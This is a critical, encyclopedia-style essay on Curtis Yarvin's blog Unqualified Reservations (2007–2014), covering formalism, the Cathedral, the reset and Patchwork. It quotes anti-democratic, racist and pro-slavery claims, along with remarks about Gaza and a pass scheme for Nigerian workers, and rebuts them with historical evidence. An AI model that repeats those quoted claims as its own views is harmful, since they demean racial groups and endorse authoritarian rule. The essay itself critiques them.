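# Unqualified Reservations: Curtis Yarvin's blog as Mencius Moldbug, 2007–2014

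## How the blog began in 2007 and what its first posts argued

Unqualified Reservations was a political blog that the American programmer Curtis Yarvin wrote under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, mostly between 2007 and 2014. He argued that democracy had failed and that states should run like companies, with owners and a chief executive. The blog became the founding text of neoreaction (NRx), also called the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic online movement that also grew out of the essays of the British philosopher Nick Land.

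People still read the blog largely because Yarvin has influenced JD Vance, the US vice president, and the investor Peter Thiel. The authorised archive of *Unqualified Reservations* keeps the posts online and advertises a printed first volume that includes the main texts of 2007. Some critics of the present-day Yarvin think better of his old posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* credits the early Moldbug with "genuinely interesting speculations" about new kinds of autocracy, but accuses the later Yarvin of backing the sort of populist strongman he had once warned against.

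### The programmer and the pen name

Yarvin, born in 1973, left a computer science PhD program at Berkeley after a year and a half to join a technology company. In 2002 he started Urbit, a project to build a network of personal servers. His pen name, Mencius Moldbug, combines the name of a Confucian philosopher with a play on "goldbug", a word for people who want money backed by gold.

Yarvin also commented on other people's blogs. He signed himself "Mencius" on Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote at the time. A later reader wrote in *He is?*, on the forum LessWrong, that Yarvin "clearly dazzled readers" at Overcoming Bias, though the reader had arrived too late to see this firsthand.

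Yarvin learned from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises to prefer deduction from first principles over data. Murray Rothbard, Mises's American follower, taught him to turn political questions into questions of property and contract. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a student of Rothbard's, supplied the argument that a ruler who owns a country will look after it better than a politician who holds it for a few years. James Burnham, an American political theorist, taught him to look past a constitution to the people who actually rule. Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian historian, gave him a belief in order and strong rulers. The first post refers readers to Mises, Rothbard and Burnham but does not mention Hoppe or Carlyle.

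### "A formalist manifesto"

That first post, "A formalist manifesto", went up on 23 April 2007. Moldbug had already published it on another blog, 2Blowhards, and he thanks his host there in a closing note. Bryce Laliberte's *Neoreactionary Canon* (2014), a reading list of the movement's texts that a reader later turned into an e-book, reprints the post under the wrong year, 2013. The post's web address contains "2007/04", and Moldbug writes in it of "any intellectual in 2007".

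He begins by rejecting the existing ideologies. Progressivism, he writes, has been the creed of nearly all writers and thinkers for a century, so educated readers have been surrounded by it too long to see its faults. He thinks American conservatism suffers from its audience and from having to despise whatever progressives adore. He considers moderation an absence of thought. A moderate in Vienna in 1907 admired the Habsburg emperor, while a moderate in 2007 admired the European Union, and he argues that the centre moved because people pushed it, which gives people a reason to push hard. He treats libertarianism most favourably, but says that nobody has ever put it into practice and doubts that a libertarian society would last.

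None of this refutes a progressive belief. It gives a reason to suspect that readers have never examined theirs, which is a weaker thing.

Moldbug's positive argument starts from organised violence, which by his count killed a couple of hundred million people in the twentieth century. He calls poverty and global warming "basically insignificant" by comparison. He wants to treat violence as an engineering problem, in which any solution that works is acceptable. He thinks pacifism doesn't work because a single person who rejects it ends up ruling everybody else.

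The central step in Moldbug's argument is to define violence as breaking or replacing the rule about who owns what. Without such a rule, nobody can tell whether the thief who takes a wallet or the owner who chases him with a gun is being violent. People will always want the same wallets, but he thinks they fight only when they do not know in advance who will end up with one. He sums this up as "violence equals conflict plus uncertainty". He applies the formula to war as well, arguing that an army told by an infallible oracle that it would lose would have no reason to fight.

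Moldbug says in the manifesto that rules come from agreements, and that a person who agrees to nothing can go and live in the jungle. He treats a promise not to kill anyone on the street as an agreement with the street's owner. Streets therefore need owners, and because separately owned streets would lead to disputes, he considers a city or something larger the sensible unit of ownership.

Yarvin rejects any attempt to settle who owns what by sharing things out fairly. He argues that people would quarrel over what counts as equal, since apples and oranges are hard to compare, and that equal holdings would not stay equal once people could give and trade. His main objection is that redistribution begins by taking things from people who will resist. He also doubts that any principle could return Haifa to the Palestinians without also returning London to the Welsh. Formalism, his name for the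 new ideology, therefore legally recognises whatever power people and institutions already hold as their property.

Applying this principle to the United States, Moldbug argues that Washington owns its territory because it controls it, and owns the right to collect taxes because it collects them, which makes Americans its serfs. He doesn't consider this a great hardship, since most of them already spend part of the week working for some other corporation. In his view, the country is a large company with enormous assets, heavy debts and no clear purpose. He proposes finding out who has actual power in it, issuing shares in proportion, and letting the shareholders decide whether to restructure the firm, liquidate it or spin off its cities. The New York Times would receive "quite a few shares", because its support would make the plan much more likely to succeed. He would treat debts the same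 way, turning a pension promise that depends on politics into a fixed claim that its holder can sell.

Moldbug is careless with some of his supporting facts. He writes that the country has not balanced its budget since the 1830s, but it ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001. He also asks for one significant event that followed from George W. Bush's victory over John Kerry in 2004, but Bush appointed two Supreme Court justices in the next two years.

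### A worked example, and a test

A hypothetical port earns $10 million a year. The town council officially runs it, but the dockers' union can close it with a strike and the local newspaper can block any plan it dislikes. Over the years, the union has won 50% of all disputes, the council 30% and the newspaper 20%. Each spends $1 million a year fighting the other two. A formalist would end the fighting by issuing 100 shares, with 50 going to the union, 30 to the council and 20 to the newspaper.

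| | Shares | Yearly gain while fighting | Yearly dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockers' union | 50 | $4m | $5m |
| Town council | 30 | $2m | $3m |
| Newspaper | 20 | $1m | $2m |

Everyone is better off by the million they used to waste. If the newspaper doesn't want to run a port, it can sell its shares to someone who does. This is the idea's main attraction, and it doesn't require anyone to become a better person.

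If the port installs automatic cranes, the council no longer needs the dockers and could win 70 percent of the income in a new fight. That would be $7 million, or $6 million after the $1 million cost of fighting. Its dividend is only $3 million, so it has a strong reason to tear up the certificates. In general, a party with a fraction *s* of the shares, which could win a fraction *p* of the income *V* by a fight costing *c*, will keep the peace only while *sV* ≥ *pV* − *c*. In the port, this means the certificates hold only while no party's *p* exceeds its *s* by more than ten percentage points.

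Formally recording who holds power removes the motive to seize it only while the distribution of power stays the same. The formalist could reissue the shares whenever strength shifts, but people would then have a reason to compete for strength again. Or he could freeze the shares and have someone enforce them. Courts and police can do this for a port, but a sovereign state has no authority above it. Moldbug asks in the manifesto who makes the rules "unbreakable" but does not answer there. He later gave part of his answer with neocameralism, his design for a state whose shareholders appoint and dismiss a chief executive.

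The first allocation has a similar problem. If shares are allocated according to power, every claimant has a reason to display power just before the count, so the dockers would have a reason to strike that month. Whoever draws up the register also holds more power than anyone on it, by the formalist's own measure.

emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025) raises other objections. It argues that poverty and climate breakdown are among the causes of violence, so nobody can put them off until violence has ended. That seems right, and it undermines the ranking of problems on which the whole manifesto rests. It also notes that Moldbug held up Hong Kong as a model ten years after its return to China, while Beijing was encroaching on democracy there. Moldbug accurately called the city a "subsidiary", but a subsidiary is well governed only as long as its parent company wants it to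 be. The complaint that he ignores the purposes listed in the Constitution's Preamble is weaker, because an official could not learn from that list whether to put justice, defence or the general welfare first.

The strongest objection concerns the citizens. emptywheel compares Moldbug to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in the 1920s thought modern society was too complex for ordinary voters and wanted experts to guide government. The philosopher John Dewey replied that taking part in the decisions of one's own community is good in itself and develops a person's abilities. A dividend cannot replace that participation. The townspeople do not even appear in the port example, because they never won a dispute.

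The best formalist answer is that fairness was never the aim. In a passage that the economics site Econlib quotes, Moldbug writes that "the purpose of property is to prevent violence" and that the formalist cares about the stability of property rights, not their moral legitimacy. On this view, every title goes back to some old theft, and peace requires people to stop disputing those thefts. A bad allocation that everyone can sell out of may also be better than a fair one that needs constant policing. This is a strong case for leaving settled borders alone, but a much weaker one for issuing new shares in a country where, by his own account, nobody knows who is in charge, because the new shares would create the claims people then fight over.

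He also shifts the basis of his argument from consent to control. In the argument about streets, people are bound by what they agreed to. In the argument about the United States, only control matters, and he dismisses how Washington acquired its powers as "all just history". The serf consents only in the sense that he has not moved away. Omniorthogonal's *three forms of antipolitics* (2015) traces the appeal of libertarianism among nerds to a wish to replace political reality with something simpler, and attributes basically the same motive to Moldbug, which fits his shift from consent to control.

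### Ten red pills

The manifesto ends with an attack on democracy, which Moldbug calls "a sort of symbolic violence". He followed it with "The case against democracy: ten red pills", which Moldbug Abridged, a site that condenses his early posts, dates to the next day. The red pill comes from the film *The Matrix*, whose hero must choose between a blue pill that preserves a comfortable illusion and a red pill that ends it. On the blog, a red pill is an idea that breaks the reader's trust in accepted politics. Moldbug compares his reader to a Catholic in sixteenth-century Spain, who has little chance of doubting the faith because family, friends and government all share it.

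Each pill pairs a standard belief with his replacement:

- Europe, the United States and Japan are pleasant because of the rule of law, to which democracy is irrelevant or harmful.
- Democracy is a milder relative of fascism and communism.
- The modern state flails about without direction, and its permanent civil service holds the power.
- Journalists, professors and NGOs are part of the state too.
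- Right-wing politicians are a harmless nuisance.
- "Apolitical" democracy is a contradiction, because all democracy is partisan.
- The present system comes from Franklin Roosevelt and his fellow Progressives, who broke classical liberalism and then complained that it did not work.
- Ahead lies stagnation of the late Soviet kind, with a probable collapse within ten years.

He offers these as things to think about and does not argue for them in the post. The forecast failed, as the system was still in place in 2017. He kept the claim about journalists and professors and later developed it into the idea of the Cathedral, his name for the universities and the press, which he considered the real rulers of modern democracies.

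The pills also conflict with each other. If civil servants and professors govern the West, then the West is barely democratic, and its faults cannot count against democracy. Moldbug does credit the West's post-war success to the absence of democracy in the manifesto. His example of real democracy is occupied Iraq, which he compares with Dubai. He concedes that history offers no controlled experiments, but he is comparing a country in the middle of a war with a rich trading port at peace.

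### "How Dawkins Got Pwned"

If professors and journalists hold power, it matters what they believe and where those beliefs came from, and Moldbug was already approaching this question that April. In "Why do atheists believe in religion?", which Moldbug Abridged dates to 25 April, he imagined that the Nazis had done everything they did in the name of Thor. The Allies would then have been suppressing a religion, although nothing about the Nazis' conduct had changed. He concluded that belief in gods is the wrong place to draw a line between creeds. By this reasoning, the separation of church and state in the United States keeps a creed that mentions God out of public schools, but lets in a church that drops God and keeps its other doctrines.

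In the autumn he developed this into a long series about the biologist Richard Dawkins, author of *The God Delusion*. The series began in about September 2007. Part 5 is dated 25 October in the blog's archive, and part 6 followed in November. One reposted copy, *How Dawkins got pwnd* (Moldbug, 2007), runs to 37,941 words. "Pwnd", or "pwned", is internet slang for having lost control of one's own machine to an intruder.

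Moldbug borrows Dawkins's own theory that ideas, or "memes", spread by copying from mind to mind, much as genes spread by reproduction. In this theory, a religion is a bundle of memes, or a "memeplex". A memeplex can spread without helping the people who carry it. A celibate priest, for example, spreads Christianity but leaves no children. Moldbug calls such a memeplex a parasite, and in part 1 he sets out to design the most successful one possible.

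It would spread in three ways. Parents would pass it to small children. Schools and universities would spread it more powerfully, since they also train the next generation of teachers; Yarvin's example is the Allies' use of education to end militarism in Germany and Japan. Among adults, it would pass from people of high status to people of low status, so it would have to be fashionable. To do harm, it would need a delusion that believers could profess to prove their loyalty, and it would have to draw everybody into politics. To last, it should make its hosts feel good about themselves and keep a weak opposition alive for them to rail against.

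Moldbug then argues that American fundamentalism fits the template badly, because the law bars it from the schools and nobody at a chic Manhattan dinner party professes it. He proposes Dawkins's own belief system instead. Moldbug (2007), in *How Dawkins got pwned (part 4)*, names it Universalism and calls it "a nontheistic Christian sect", more or less the same thing as progressivism, humanism or political correctness. He traces its descent through the English Puritans. Pollack (2024), in *pwned 4*, reproduces the passage in which Moldbug labels Dawkins a Christian atheist, then a Protestant atheist, a Calvinist atheist and an Anglo-Calvinist atheist. *How Dawkins got pwned (part 5)* (2007) calls Universalism "the planet's dominant religion".

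The claim that secular progressivism descends from Puritanism could be tested in the way scholars trace the copying of manuscripts. They look for shared mistakes, because two scribes rarely make the same mistake independently. The equivalent here would be Puritan doctrines that other traditions lack but that survive in secular progressivism. Named teachers and institutions would also have to have passed those doctrines down in the right order. Colleges that Puritans founded and that shed their theology over two centuries are evidence of this kind. It would count against the claim if the same beliefs arose where Puritan influence had not reached, or if they came just as plausibly from the French Enlightenment, Catholic social teaching or Jewish socialism.

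The most likely problem with tracing the descent of ideas is mixed parentage. Animals inherit only from their parents, but thinkers can borrow from anybody, and after enough borrowing a family tree no longer describes the history. Baduin, one of the blog's commenters, suggested that Universalism was really two traditions, one of them the "Old Left" of the classical Enlightenment. Moldbug (2007) concedes much of the point in *Interstitial comments on Dawkins*. He writes that genes are digital and memes are not, which is enough "to shatter any logical abstraction", and he keeps the family tree only as an aid to intuition. This leaves the descent from Puritanism as a suggestive reading of history. The part about New England colleges and reformers is plausible, but the extension to a single creed that rules the planet has far less support.

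Calling an idea a parasite needs separate proof, because success in copying shows nothing about truth. Physics also spreads through schools and carries prestige. Moldbug accepts this and requires a parasite to contain a delusion. He adds that when two sets of memes conflict, at least one must be unhealthy, since "a healthy meme is true by definition". Eruditorum Press, which published an extract from the book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, called this "preposterously manichean". The criticism is fair, since two people can weigh liberty and equality differently without either being deluded. Moldbug's description of a parasite also fits parts of Unqualified Reservations quite well, since they present a difficult doctrine, flatter readers who accept it and treat all resistance as a symptom.

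The argument therefore depends on whether Universalism is false. *How Dawkins got pwned (part 6)* (2007) ends its list of what Moldbug thinks he has established with the claim that Universalists hold "rather unsupported conclusions about biology" and doubtful theories of history. The conclusions about biology are chiefly that human populations do not differ in inherited mental ability. Yarvin has argued that white people have inherently higher IQs than black people, but gaps in test scores do not establish that, because the groups also differ in schooling, wealth and treatment. Tracing the belief in equality to the Puritans would not show whether it is true.

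## An Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives, 2008

In his Dawkins series, Moldbug argued that Dawkins's atheist beliefs were really a religion. In *An open letter to open-minded progressives*, he tried to talk other believers out of it. The letter came out in fourteen parts between 17 April and 17 July 2008 and runs to more than 100,000 words. An editor later compiled it as a book with his permission. Moldbug wanted to lead readers from mild doubt about the New York Times to the conclusion that the whole American government needs replacing.

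### Two viruses and two tribes

Moldbug writes that he grew up progressive but lost his trust in progressivism. He uses the playwright David Mamet as an example of how not to persuade anyone. Mamet had just announced that he was no longer a "brain-dead liberal" and had become a conservative. To explain his objection, Moldbug imagines a country where everyone is either Catholic or Hindu. He says it is hard enough to free a man from the Catholic Church without also asking him to accept Kali.

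Moldbug points out that progressives already believe a hundred million conservatives, many of them intelligent, live under a mass delusion spread by Fox News. He calls this delusion virus X. Progressives assume that the Times and public radio give them antibodies. Moldbug thinks it simpler to suppose that they carry a virus Y. Like the memes of the Dawkins series, both viruses spread whether or not they are true, so they have "no consistent relationship to reality".

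This shows only that progressives could be wrong in the way they think conservatives are. Institutions differ in how well they catch their own mistakes, and in 2003 the Times itself exposed its reporter Jayson Blair for inventing stories. Moldbug admits here that he has not yet found a real reason to doubt progressivism.

He then describes the carriers. Brahmins, named after the Hindu priestly caste, work with their minds and earn their rank through universities or similar institutions, so anyone can join. He considers them America's ruling class because they write its public policy. Townies are conservative suburbanites whom Brahmins look down on. Fashions pass from Brahmins to Townies, as health food and espresso did, and he thinks opinions do too, reaching Fox News twenty or thirty years after the Times. He concludes that a virus would be more likely to last if it infected Brahmins.

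This is a recognisable sketch of two hostile kinds of white American, but it describes the electorate poorly, since Barack Obama won a majority of voters without a college degree that November.

### Independence, nationalism and colonial rule

Moldbug takes his first puzzle from a Times article on malaria, which said that independence movements brought Africa freedom, but often also civil war, poverty, corruption and the collapse of medical care. He asks what this "freedom" can be if it outweighs all that. He also finds it odd that Rhodesia, which declared independence in 1965, had to return to British control before it could become properly independent as Zimbabwe in 1980. Meanwhile, no one recognized Somaliland, which ran itself and received no foreign aid.

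He concludes that most new states were never independent. They took $2.6 trillion in aid after 1960 and copied Western institutions instead of reviving their own. Algeria and Vietnam both had a "National Liberation Front". He calls such countries "muppet states" and thinks that colonial government, despite its faults, often served its subjects better.

The Rhodesian puzzle is easy to answer because the government that declared independence in 1965 represented a white minority of about one person in twenty, while "independence" in 1980 meant that everyone else could vote. Copying Western institutions doesn't prove dependence, because Japan and Siam copied them without becoming colonies. Moldbug also chooses his disasters selectively. Life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 40 in 1960 to about 50 in 1990. Since independence, India has had no famine on the scale of the one in Bengal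 in 1943, under British rule. Zimbabwe and the civil wars do support his argument, but a fair comparison would also include the Belgian Congo.

He next asks why progressives admire Vietnamese or Czech nationalism but fear the German or Southern kind. The usual answer is that some nations want their own state while others want to take their neighbours', though this does not fully explain the case of the Germans whom the 1919 peace settlement placed inside Czechoslovakia. Moldbug's answer is that progressives consider nationalists good when they serve the "international community" and bad when they defy it. He uses Naples as an example, having found it filthy and frightening on holiday. He read in a travellers' companion to the city that it had been rich and lively until liberals destroyed its kingdom in 1860. Italy's first census, in 1861, found that more than four in five southerners could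 not read, compared with about half of the people in Piedmont.

The third puzzle is why people hate Nazism so much more than communism. Moldbug does not defend the Nazis, but he notes that the Allies fought beside Stalin, burned cities full of civilians and did little to save the Jews. He is right that the Allies did not go to war over the Holocaust, and few historians think they did.

He argues that all three puzzles would make sense if the "international community" were a predator. But his father was an American diplomat, and he knows that such people are decent and mean well. So he needs a theory in which decent people do a predator's work without noticing.

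In part 5, he proposes an alternative foreign policy of recognising every government that actually controls its territory and giving aid to none of them. Each state could then respond to attacks as it liked. He writes that if Israel had to turn Gaza's population into biofuel to stop attacks from there, "so be it". He adds that this would be unjustifiable unless nothing else could end the war, and that Gazans are normal people who would choose peace. Even so, his rule lets the enemy's needs override any protection for civilians.

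### The W-force

Moldbug defines a reactionary as someone who believes in order, even if the order is arbitrary, and puts Charles I at the far right of the political spectrum. He calls himself a Jacobite, a supporter of the exiled Stuart kings. Reactionaries have mostly lost for several centuries, and he calls whatever keeps defeating them the W-force, after the Whigs, the English party that sided with Parliament against the crown.

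He rejects three explanations:

- **Random drift.** Opinions might wander, with every generation calling its own position progress. He answers that a random walk would sometimes turn back, and politics does not.
- **Technical progress.** Science accumulates, but Aristotle already knew all our forms of government.
- **Good defeating evil.** In the French Revolution, well-meaning people started something that ruthless people finished. Scruples are a handicap in a fight.

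The second of these deserves more attention than he gives it. Printing, factories and contraception could change which of the old forms of government people would tolerate without creating a new one.

Moldbug's own explanation comes from Saul Alinsky, the Chicago activist whose methods Obama once taught. Alinsky asked his students why they wanted to organise, and when they talked about helping others, he shouted that they wanted power. Moldbug thinks this is true of progressive movements in general, and that they let people gang up on an enemy and feel charitable about it. The goal may be good (he supports gay marriage himself), but he thinks a movement with no prospect of victory would attract few people.

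Moldbug compares the state to an inverted pendulum, a stick balanced on its end. Keeping the stick upright takes hardly any force, but the further it leans, the faster it falls and the more force it takes to hold. He concludes that a king should concede nothing, because every concession makes the next one harder to refuse. In this comparison, Hitler was a reactionary who tried to pull back a pendulum that had already fallen a long way, which took enormous brutality. Moldbug's examples of upright states are Singapore, Dubai and China, which he says need very little repression. He says China fired on the crowds in 1989 and got twenty years of peace and prosperity as a result.

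His other comparison is with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. He argues that progressives win power by taking small pieces of the state, so more and more people have a say in every decision. Complexity is not the same as entropy, and governments do sometimes become simpler, as France's did under Napoleon. But the process of getting a building permit in San Francisco illustrates his point.

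The pendulum fits the monarchy's decline after 1688 very well. The Jacobites said then that a "constitutional" monarch would end up as an ornament, and two centuries later they were right. But Charles I was executed after years of refusing to compromise. Moldbug would say that Charles had already given way by letting Parliament execute his minister Strafford. Every king has conceded something, though, so this reply could explain any king's fall. China is also a poor example of cheap stability, because by 2011 it was budgeting more for internal security than for defence.

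Politics has also moved right at times. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The top American income tax rate fell from 91 percent in 1963 to 28 percent in 1988. Moldbug says that the Constitution always "seems to live to the left", and that he has never heard anyone propose reading rights for fetuses into it, but the Republican platform of 1984 had proposed this. The Supreme Court upheld an individual right to own a handgun while the series was still running, and in 2022 it removed the right to abortion.

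Moldbug can fairly reply that these are small exceptions to a very long trend, since nobody is about to bring back slavery or rotten boroughs. The trend is real for suffrage and legal equality, but in economics it is partly a matter of labels. He explains that free trade was a left-wing cause when it hurt landowners and a right-wing one once it hurt the left's new supporters. American Progressives also campaigned for Prohibition and eugenics, and people stopped thinking of those causes as left-wing after they failed. The claim that the left always wins is true by definition if "left" means whatever the winners came to believe.

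Moldbug also writes that no right-wing insurgency has ever succeeded, and that communist oppression in Eastern Europe never provoked anything close to one. He takes both as evidence that rebels win only when a government is weak or includes people who sympathize with them. But Lithuanian and Ukrainian partisans fought Soviet rule for years after 1945. In the 1870s, the federal government allowed white paramilitaries to drive out the elected Reconstruction governments of several Southern states.

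### Were the kings any better?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who later wrote Astral Codex Ten, answered the movement in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (Alexander, 2013). He calls Moldbug "exceptionally far-thinking" but complains that reactionaries support feudal monarchy, absolute monarchy or a state run as a corporation, and sometimes switch among them without seeming to notice. His historical chapter on monarchy mostly answers another blogger, Michael Anissimov, who leaned towards feudal monarchy.

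This complaint fits the Open Letter. Moldbug praises Charles I in part 3, designs a state run as a company in part 6 and proposes a Stuart restoration in part 8. Switching between monarchy and the corporate state matters because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. He concedes that no state quite like his corporate one has ever existed, so his historical evidence has to come from monarchies.

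Kings have a mixed record. The English crown changed hands by force or usurpation five times between 1461 and 1485, in struggles that involved no democrats. Princes and emperors fought the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Emperors also headed Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia when the First World War began in July 1914, though Moldbug blames democratic crusading for much of the killing of the twentieth century.

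His best reply is that no king ever held absolute power securely. A ruler who can lose his army has to keep playing politics, and Moldbug attributes the violence to that. The argument could be right, but it replaces the claim that monarchy worked with the claim that something better than monarchy would work.

### The Cathedral

In part 4, Moldbug sorts societies by how they treat opinion. In some, the state tells people what to think, as in Nazi Germany or Elizabethan England. In an open society, ideas compete on whether they are true. He thinks the modern West is a "consensus society", in which the press and universities (the Cathedral) control the state. He calls their shared account of the world the Synopsis.

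In Yarvin's account, nobody gives the orders. When censorship ends, public opinion still confers power, so people who shape opinion compete for power as well as for truth. Those willing to use any idea that rallies a coalition beat those who insist on accuracy. Nonsense can even beat truth, because believing it proves loyalty, as he had argued in the Dawkins series. There is only one government to capture, and whoever captures it can fund friends and penalise rivals. After that, the ideas that survive in the universities are those that give the universities more to do.

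As evidence, he asks whether Harvard or Yale is further to the left. He argues that hardly anyone can say, but everyone knows Harvard has moved left since 1958. He compares the universities to the main pack in a bicycle race, all moving in the same direction at the same speed.

Part 7 dates the takeover to 1933. Reformers had already replaced political patronage in the civil service with examinations, which favoured the educated. Franklin Roosevelt then came to Washington with his "Brain Trust" of Columbia professors, including Raymond Moley and Rexford Tugwell. Since then, Moldbug argues, experts have made "public policy" and elected politicians have had about as much power as the Queen. He calls the Democrats the "Inner Party", which hands decisions to the Cathedral. He calls the Republicans the "Outer Party", which pretends to oppose the Cathedral and so keeps voters believing they have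 a choice. Politicians who really attacked the Cathedral, such as Joseph McCarthy in America and Enoch Powell in Britain, had huge support at first but ended in disgrace.

His own source undermines the date. He quotes the historian James Truslow Adams at length on the professors, but Adams writes there that Roosevelt was "always making final decision himself". Moley resigned within months. Moldbug also claims that the invasion of Iraq was the only major policy George W. Bush's Republicans pursued that Democrats would not have, which overlooks the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Parliament restricted Commonwealth immigration again in 1971, three years after Powell's most famous speech. Moldbug thought it impossible to imagine anyone like these men in 2008, but eight years later Donald Trump won the presidency by promising mass deportations, with almost every large newspaper against him.

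It is hard to say what Moldbug would accept as a refutation. In his account, when professors agree, their shared view is the Synopsis, and any disagreement shows only that the Cathedral contains both sides. A conservative's defeat proves the Cathedral's strength. A conservative who wins either holds office without power or has helped make the rest of the Cathedral's program look bipartisan.

A testable version of Moldbug's claim that universities govern the country would be that what professors believe now predicts what governments do in twenty years better than the wishes of voters or businesses do. Gay marriage supports this, since it went from a campus cause to a national right in 2015. Trade and climate count against it. Academic economists overwhelmingly dislike tariffs, but presidents of both parties have since raised them. Economists have also long favoured a carbon tax, but Congress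 has never passed one. Moldbug describes something real when he writes about the uniformity of universities, and he was right that it needs no conspiracy, but he mostly assumes the much larger claim that they govern the country.

### Slavery and race

Moldbug thinks the Cathedral's policies are good at creating dependency, and that dependency is another name for power. A patron feeds and protects a client, and in return the client owes loyalty and obedience. He sees the same relationship between parent and child and between master and slave. Citing the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*, he says slavery can be "natural and healthy". A slave, he writes, is legally and socially "an adult child", and people fit into dominance and submission almost as easily as into families. He objects that the welfare state provides the support without the discipline.

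The comparison of slaves with children fails on basic facts. Children grow up, and parents may not sell them. American slaveholders sold hundreds of thousands of people away from their families, and a slave's children were slaves too. Aristotle himself conceded that many slaves were slaves only because they had lost a war. For an accurate picture, Moldbug recommends *Roll, Jordan, Roll* by the historian Eugene Genovese. But Genovese comes close to arguing the opposite of what Moldbug wants from him, describing the planters' paternalism as a way to discipline the enslaved and justify exploiting them.

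Part 8 includes a test on Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when freed slaves in the South could vote and hold office. Moldbug asks readers to choose between modern historians such as Eric Foner and John Hope Franklin, who defend it, and older writers such as John Burgess, who thought it was a disaster. He prefers the older writers because they lived through Reconstruction, and says no facts are in dispute. Freed people also lived through it, and many told Congress in 1871 about whippings and murders by the Ku Klux Klan. Burgess considered black people incapable of governing themselves.

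Moldbug calls affirmative action a "racial spoils system". He also imagines a program that lets Nigerians work in America if they carry passes, live in separate housing and keep off the streets at night. He admits that this has all the major features of apartheid, then asks whether the Nigerians would be better off at home. He is challenging progressives who reject racism but accept borders, though birthplace is as much an accident as skin colour. This is a good challenge, and many supporters of open borders make it too. He was willing to bet that in about thirty years Americans would regard deportation as they already regarded racism, but eighteen years later the federal government has moved in the opposite direction.

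### The reset

Moldbug rejects three ways of opposing the system. He argues that right-wing violence worked in the 1930s only because sympathetic judges let the thugs off, and no such judges remain. Conservatives who join the institutions to change them end up working for them. Winning an election gains only the office, and it frightens progressives into working harder. He thinks Republicans would hurt Democrats most by dissolving their own party.

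Moldbug instead proposes a reset, in which a new government completely replaces the old one in an orderly way. Part 10, "A simple sovereign bankruptcy procedure", models this on company bankruptcy, in which a receiver takes over from the managers, keeps what works, closes what does not and settles with the creditors. He wants a receiver with full authority over Washington, and an end to the official standing of the universities and the press. He suggests that the country's licensed pilots choose the receiver, because people already trust them with their lives. For England, he suggests the princely family of Liechtenstein, which is due to inherit the Stuart claim.

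A company's receiver answers to a court, but the one Moldbug proposed for Washington would not. The nearest recent example, the occupation of Iraq, was also discouraging. In 2003 the American occupiers dissolved the army and purged the ruling party from the civil service, and many of the men they dismissed joined the insurgency. Germany after 1945 went far better, but there the Allies had armies in place and kept or rehired many of the old officials. Moldbug can answer that the occupiers of Iraq were weak and wanted to build a democracy, but that does not explain who would be strong enough to reset the strongest government in the world.

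The last three parts deal with tactics, and the final one, "Rules for reactionaries", takes its title from Alinsky's *Rules for Radicals*. Moldbug wants lawful and peaceful change. He argues that opponents should first break the Cathedral's hold on educated opinion by being more truthful than it is, and then ask for full power at once, since half measures would strengthen the W-force. This strategy is hard to reconcile with part 4, where he argued that ideas useful for winning power usually beat ideas that are merely true.

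## The proposed replacement for democracy: Patchwork and A Gentle Introduction, 2008–2009

The reset that Moldbug proposed in the Open Letter would remove the old government. In late 2008 he wrote four posts on what should replace it. An editor later compiled them as a book, *Patchwork* (Yarvin, 2008). *Patchwork, A Reader* (Cave Complex) reprints them alongside essays by Nick Land, Peter Thiel and others.

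Moldbug wants to divide the world into tens or even hundreds of thousands of small independent countries, or "patches", each owned by a company, or "realm". Residents would have no say in how the company governs, but they could move. He describes the design as all "exit" and no "voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and for complaining to it.

### A state with shareholders

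He calls this form of government neocameralism, after cameralism, the science of administration that served eighteenth-century German princes. Anyone may buy a realm's shares anonymously, except perhaps its residents, who might vote to benefit themselves at the other owners' expense. The shareholders choose a chief executive, whom Moldbug calls the Delegate, and a majority of them can dismiss her at any time for any reason. Until they do, she has total power, making the laws, commanding the army and hearing the final appeal in every court case.

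Moldbug says he would prefer a morally responsible government, but he does not think anyone can build one. A constitution that limits the government needs a person or court to enforce it, and that enforcer then holds the final power. He considers the owners' wish for profit more dependable, because nobody has to enforce it.

A realm's main asset is its land, which is worth most where people want to live. A Delegate who tolerates muggings or crooked judges therefore lowers the value of the shares, and the shareholders replace her. For revenue, Moldbug suggests that landowners name a price for their own property, pay a percentage of that price in tax and sell to anyone who offers it. Landowners who name a low price to save tax risk losing the property.

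His example is San Francisco under a company called Friscorp. Every resident carries a radio identity card and gives the company a DNA sample and an iris scan. Cameras cover public places, and cars report who is in them. In return, he expects residents to have less crime than Japan and to be free to think and say what they like, though they have no political freedom. He argues that democratic governments have to manage opinion because their power comes from it, but a realm does not, because its residents' beliefs cannot change who rules them.

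The closest real examples do not support this. Moldbug names the Gulf and East Asia as the most Patchwork-like places of his day, but the United Arab Emirates has jailed people for criticising rulers whom voters could not remove. He could reply that those rulers do not yet feel secure enough.

### Locks on the weapons

When an ordinary company sacks its boss, it can ask the police to escort him out, but in a realm the Delegate commands all the police. Moldbug's solution is a cryptographic chain of command, in which every weapon has a lock that opens only with an electronic authorisation. Authorisations pass from the Delegate through her officers to individual guns. Her own authority lapses unless the shareholders regularly renew it with a master key.

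No shareholder holds the whole key, because Moldbug relies on secret sharing, a technique that Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. In the simplest version of Shamir's method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it because countless lines pass through a single point. Curves with more bends need more points, so the designers can require any number of holders, such as 51 out of 100.

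If a general rebelled, the owners would stop authorising his weapons, and any unit that stayed loyal could defeat him. A rebellious Delegate might last a few days before her successor had her "captured and shot". Moldbug thinks the lack of this technology explains why there have been no neocameralist states. Astral Codex Ten later described the proposal as a mixture of 18th-century monarchy and "22nd century cyberpunk".

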